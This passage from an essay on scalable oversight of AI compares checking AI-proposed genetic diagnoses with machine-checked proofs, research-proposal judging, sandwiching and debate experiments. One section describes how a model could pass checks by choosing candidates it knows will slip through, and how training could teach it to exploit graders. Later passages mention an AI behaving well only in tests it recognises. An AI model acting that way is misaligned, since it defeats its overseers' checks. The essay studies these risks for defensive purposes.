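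Share of accepted answers that are right = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of the model's answers that are right, s is the chance that a right answer passes all the checks, and f is the chance that a wrong one does.

Suppose that 2% of a model's candidate diagnoses are right and that 90% of the right ones are accepted. For 90% of the accepted candidates to be right, no more than about one in 490 wrong candidates can get through. Three independent checks that each let through one wrong candidate in eight would be just enough, because together they would let through one in 512.

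That calculation depends heavily on the checks being independent. If 1% of wrong candidates passed all three checks for the same reason, the share of accepted candidates that were right would fall from 90% to 61%. A fourth check with the same weakness would raise it only to 64%. The CFTR variant that researchers once blamed for cystic fibrosis is an example of such a candidate, because most further family tests would have seemed to confirm it. A team in that position gains more from one check of a different kind than from several more of the same kind.

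### What makes the answers checkable

A genetic diagnosis fits on one line that names a variant, a gene and a disease, so reviewers know exactly what to test. Many outputs people want from AI are much longer. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), which studies people without programming expertise who direct an AI to write software, notes that reviewing a large codebase takes substantial expertise. Longer outputs also have more places for errors. If a plan has 100 steps and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, the whole plan has only a 37% chance of being right.

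The diagnosis also has consequences that someone can observe fairly soon. If the variant causes the invented girl's epilepsy, her affected brother should carry it too, and the current through her ion channels should be abnormal. An AI's forecast of a law's effects over the next 30 years also has observable consequences, but they come too late to help anyone decide whether to pass the law.

Genetics has an unusual advantage because some of the evidence has to come from outside the AI. A harmless variant has a 1/8 chance of following the disease through the girl's family whether a weak model or a strong one proposed it, as long as the model had no access to the relatives' DNA. Most methods of scalable oversight lack this advantage. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites a study by Engels and colleagues of four games in which a weaker overseer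 faced a stronger AI. Under every method tested, oversight succeeded less often as the AI grew stronger.

Reviewers also need to be able to classify a finding as "uncertain". Without that option, the Boston team would have had to either tell a patient that a deletion in S1PR1 causes vitiligo or discard the idea. Many families receive no usable answer for years as a result, but reviewers don't have to overstate the evidence.

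Laboratories know roughly how often their checks fail because they can test them on variants and patients whose answers they already have. Measuring this gets harder as AI improves. People solved the existing cases, so those cases only show how well a check works on problems people can solve. When a model proposes a new disease gene, for example, there are no known pathogenic variants in that gene to use as controls. A team has to either assume that its error rates hold for the harder problems or wait until enough of the new answers have been settled to measure them again.

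Genetics teams can usually wait, though waiting is hard on families. A laboratory can take weeks to measure a current, and a variant can remain uncertain until another patient appears. A newborn in intensive care, however, may not have that long. An AI agent that changes a company's software thousands of times a day leaves no time to check each change this way unless the company makes it wait.

### Proofs that a program can check

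Mathematics now has some of the clearest examples of people accepting answers they could not have found. On October 18, 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A version of the proof in Lean was ready the next day, and OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced the result on October 26.

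Lean is a programming language for proofs. A person or an AI writes the theorem and every step of the proof in Lean, and a program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The check does not depend on any understanding of waves, or on who wrote the proof or why. Scientific American wrote of another OpenAI result, on the equations of fluid motion, that certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness."

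When a program can check a proof, an expert can accept the result before understanding the proof. Henry Yuen proved a weaker version of a theorem in quantum computing in 2016, and OpenAI's model later proved the stronger version. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumed that the model's proof was correct because there was a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, but said he would need time to digest it. A geneticist could not accept a diagnosis that quickly, since no program can check that a disease explains a patient's symptoms.

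People still have some checking to do, because a strict check can confirm the answer to a slightly different question from the one they meant to ask. A Lean proof establishes only the statement in the file, so someone has to read that statement and make sure it is the theorem mathematicians wanted. This is usually far less work than reading the proof. Similarly, a genetics laboratory can be right that a variant is pathogenic even if the variant does not explain the patient's illness.

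A proof written only in ordinary mathematical language is much harder to check. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about ten research-level problems in specialised fields, says that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Translating a proof into Lean lets a program check what few people could. Similarly, genetics experiments that measure thousands of variants at once let a reviewer look up in minutes a result that used to take a laboratory months. How easily people can check a task therefore depends partly on the tools built for it.

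### Research proposals, where no quick test exists

Choosing which research to do is much harder to check. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test used 92 pairs of proposals on which the raters had clear preferences. The best model, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the raters 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Guessing would give 50%, and each model's margin of error is about 10 percentage points.

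Baig and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol performed near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

The scores measure agreement with people, because nobody carried out the proposals and there are no results to show which would have produced better research. A model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks each time it disagreed with them. In Boston, by contrast, the team could go back to the patient's data when the model disagreed with a past diagnosis, and they found that the model was right.

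Baig and colleagues made the human judgements more consistent by having raters discuss them and by keeping only the judgements that raters felt strongly about. Together, these steps raised estimated agreement from 53% to 68%. Some of the disagreements had come from simple misreadings, which discussion can correct. But raters may also agree after a discussion because one persuaded the other, so the higher agreement is better evidence of consistency than of correctness. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that raters spent only about 10 minutes on each proposal, and suspected that both the raters and the models could do better with more effort.

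Other tests of research judgement have similar problems. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* (2026) found that small changes to the evaluation setup can produce very different verdicts from AI models. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used evidence independent of the judges. Models wrote proposals from papers available in 2025, and the researchers compared these with what the same fields published in 2026. The models did much worse on concrete approaches than on broad directions. However, this test requires waiting a year, and it still measures what people chose to work on, so a brilliant idea that nobody pursued would score badly.

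AI does much better at research when someone can run the experiment and score the result. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a model designs experiments for a fixed problem and a separate coding agent runs them. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human expert on each task (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). AI agents at Anthropic also found a method for reducing deception in a language model that outperformed ideas from experienced researchers.

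frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, argues that people can delegate tasks like these even to an AI they don't trust, because anyone can measure how well it did. But people still have to decide which measurements are worth improving. The same person or team may therefore be able to oversee an AI's experiments quite well and its choice of research direction hardly at all.

Genetic diagnosis falls between proofs and research proposals:

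| Condition | Proof in Lean | Genetic diagnosis | Choice of research proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, specific answer | The statement is short, but the proof can be very long | Yes | No, a plan with many parts |
| Observable consequences | A program checks every step | Relatives' DNA, cell tests, the patient's features | Only after someone does the research |
| Evidence from outside the AI | The proof checker | Laboratories and relatives | Mostly other researchers' opinions |
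| Room for "uncertain" | An unproved conjecture stays open | A formal class | Raters can report low confidence |
| Known error rates | Very low for the checker | Partly known, from controls and solved cases | Known only as disagreement between people |
| Time needed | Often hours or days | Days to years | Often years |

### Sandwiching experiments

One way to study oversight before AI surpasses everyone is a sandwiching experiment, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The AI is more capable than a non-expert but less capable than an expert. The non-expert uses the AI to do a task they could not do alone, and the experimenters compare the result with what an expert would have accepted. This lets the experimenters measure how well the oversight worked, even though the non-expert could not.

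*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), by Bowman and colleagues, describes an early experiment of this kind, in which people talked with a language model to answer two sets of hard questions. This very simple method worked imperfectly but better than the researchers had expected. The 2026 study of non-programmers directing an AI applies the same design to a much longer task, with the goal of bringing the non-programmers' results close to what expert supervision would achieve.

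The Boston team's practice on solved cases resembled a sandwiching experiment in one way, because the team knew the answers and could count the mistakes. But the reviewers were specialists, and in the unsolved cases there was no better expert to compare them with. Laboratory tests provided some of the checking that such an expert would have done. Participants in the experiment by Bowman and colleagues had no comparable check and mostly had to get their evidence from the model they were overseeing.

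A proper sandwiching experiment in genetics would be easy to design. Doctors with no training in genetics could receive a model's candidate diagnoses for solved cases, order any tests and decide which candidates to accept. If they did nearly as well as a specialist team, that would suggest that the workflow's accuracy comes mostly from the tests. If they did much worse, the workflow probably depends on expertise that reviewers will lack when AI moves beyond what specialists know.

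### Debate between AIs

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AIs argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker AI decides between them. Researchers hope that each AI will expose the other's mistakes. They often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, compared the two using questions about scientific and technological developments that few people know well. About half the judges started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Each judge answered a question, read a short exchange and answered again. These were the results for human judges:

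| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate between two AIs | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate with a weighted vote of several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate clearly helped judges, while a single adviser did not. But judges were still wrong about 42% of the time after a debate, and the gain on related questions was too small to distinguish from chance. Among AI judges, accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 and fell from 85.3% to 79.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, although the fall could have been due to chance.

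The Boston reviewers had something closer to a single adviser, since one model generated both the candidates and the arguments for them. These results would be worrying if the reviewers had relied on those arguments alone. But they also had evidence, such as laboratory confirmation, that neither the adviser nor the debaters' judges had, and this protected them.

Elasky and colleagues studied a version of debate that looks more like scientific review. One model proposes an answer, a second model, the critic, agrees or disagrees and gives its reasons, and a weaker model judges the answer. On programming and logic problems, the criticism helped in three of five pairings, where the judge approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. For the criticism to help, the critic had to be better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge had to check the criticism instead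 of just summarising it. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes another alternative, in which the two models work through their disagreement together. In one set of tests, the weakest judges gained an average of 6.3% over debate, but stronger judges did slightly worse, probably because they had learned something from watching the models argue in debate.

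Genetics teams could use a second model as a critic to look for symptoms that the proposed disease does not explain, name the closest alternative and suggest a test to distinguish the two. The laboratory, rather than a judge, would then settle the disagreement, so it would matter much less which model argued better. In DeepRare's hypophosphatasia case, a critic that pointed to the low alkaline phosphatase could have been very useful. The critic would still need to be good enough to find the flaw, and reviewers would have to avoid treating a lack of objections as approval.

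### An AI that tries to pass the checks

Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the Boston model was trying to deceive its reviewers. This is probably the most important difference between genetics and the situations that worry AI safety researchers. Laboratories measured their error rates on honest mistakes, and those rates may not apply to an AI that looks for weaknesses in the checks.

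Suppose a published cell experiment wrongly reports 4% of harmless variants as damaging. If a model chooses a harmless variant without seeing the results, the variant has a 4% chance of passing this check. If the model looks up the results first and proposes only variants that the experiment reports as damaging, every harmless variant it proposes will pass. The experiment then can't catch any of these mistakes, even though its error rate is still 4%.

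This can happen without the AI planning to deceive anyone. If a hospital trained a model by rewarding candidates that reviewers accepted, training could favor candidates that are easy to accept. Carro and colleagues cite an experiment in which training with a weaker AI judge made models more accurate at mathematics but also taught them to exploit the judge. They also cite one in which debate reduced this kind of exploitation compared with a standard training method. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly criticizes a current model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly.

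The best defence in genetics is evidence that the AI cannot see or influence, such as the DNA of the girl's brother. Teams could hold back a relative's results or a second blood test from the AI. That would make a false candidate harder to pass, but it would not catch an AI that withheld the correct one. Mixing solved cases in with the unsolved ones would help with that only if the AI could not tell them apart.

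### Errors that nobody can take back

A wrong genetic diagnosis usually harms one patient or one family. The harm can be severe, as it was for the brother who received an unnecessary defibrillator, but other doctors can discover the mistake, and future patients can benefit because laboratories have improved their checks partly by learning from past errors. If an AI's mistake could disable a country's power grid or let a dangerous system escape human control, nobody could rely on learning from the first few failures.

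Such decisions would also need a much lower error rate. The threshold for a likely pathogenic variant allows a 10% chance of being wrong. Reducing that to one in 10,000 requires evidence about 1,100 times as strong, or four more independent tests like the one on the girl's family. Showing that the checks are that reliable would be harder. Even if all 18 Boston diagnoses are correct, the true error rate could be as high as 15%. To establish a rate below one in 10,000 with 95% confidence, a team would need about 30,000 consecutive checked answers without a mistake.

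One reply is that people can often make a large decision in smaller steps. They can test an AI's change to a power grid in a simulation, then on a small section that engineers can disconnect, before using it everywhere. This recreates some of the containment that medicine has naturally. Testing in steps won't work for all-or-nothing decisions, or for an AI that behaves well in the small tests because it recognises them.

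### More proposals than anyone can check

AI can propose diagnoses much faster than people can test them, and more computing power speeds up only the proposals. The Boston model needed minutes per case, while a functional experiment can take weeks and a search for a second patient can take years.

Mathematicians already face this problem. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI announced the release of a large batch of mathematical results in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 372 of them in *On mass-produced math*, with each taking about three hours of ordinary computing on average. About 42% came with a complete Lean proof, leaving more than 200 without one. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at this level.

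Even a correct proof creates work for people, because someone has to explain it and connect it to what the field already knows. In *Community and Company*, Huiberts complains that OpenAI leaves this work to others while releasing manuscripts that contain errors and don't properly credit earlier ideas. OpenAI described the manuscripts in its later release as a form of "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them.

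In a hospital, the danger is that reviewers will keep up by checking less carefully. In the earlier example, three checks let through one wrong candidate in 512, and 90% of the accepted candidates were right. If reviewers hurried and let through twice as many wrong candidates, the share that were right would fall to 82%. The hospital would see more diagnoses and might not notice for years that a larger share of them were wrong.

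Better tools can reduce some of the work of checking AI proposals. Cheap checks can rule out most candidates before anyone orders an expensive one, and reviewers can look up many results in published experiments. AI critics can help too, though they may share the mistakes of the AI they check. But a family has only so many relatives to test, and no tool can produce a second patient with a disease that only one person is known to have. For discoveries like the S1PR1 hypothesis, a hospital may have to limit how many proposals it takes on.

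Nobody yet knows where that limit is, because the Boston study did not measure how much work the wrong candidates caused. OpenAI recommends that studies at several hospitals follow new cases and compare AI-assisted reanalysis with standard practice, including their effects on clinicians' time and the burden of false candidates. The Manton Center will lead the next stage, with a grant from the OpenAI Foundation to develop a low-cost genetics assistant that does not depend on one company's models.
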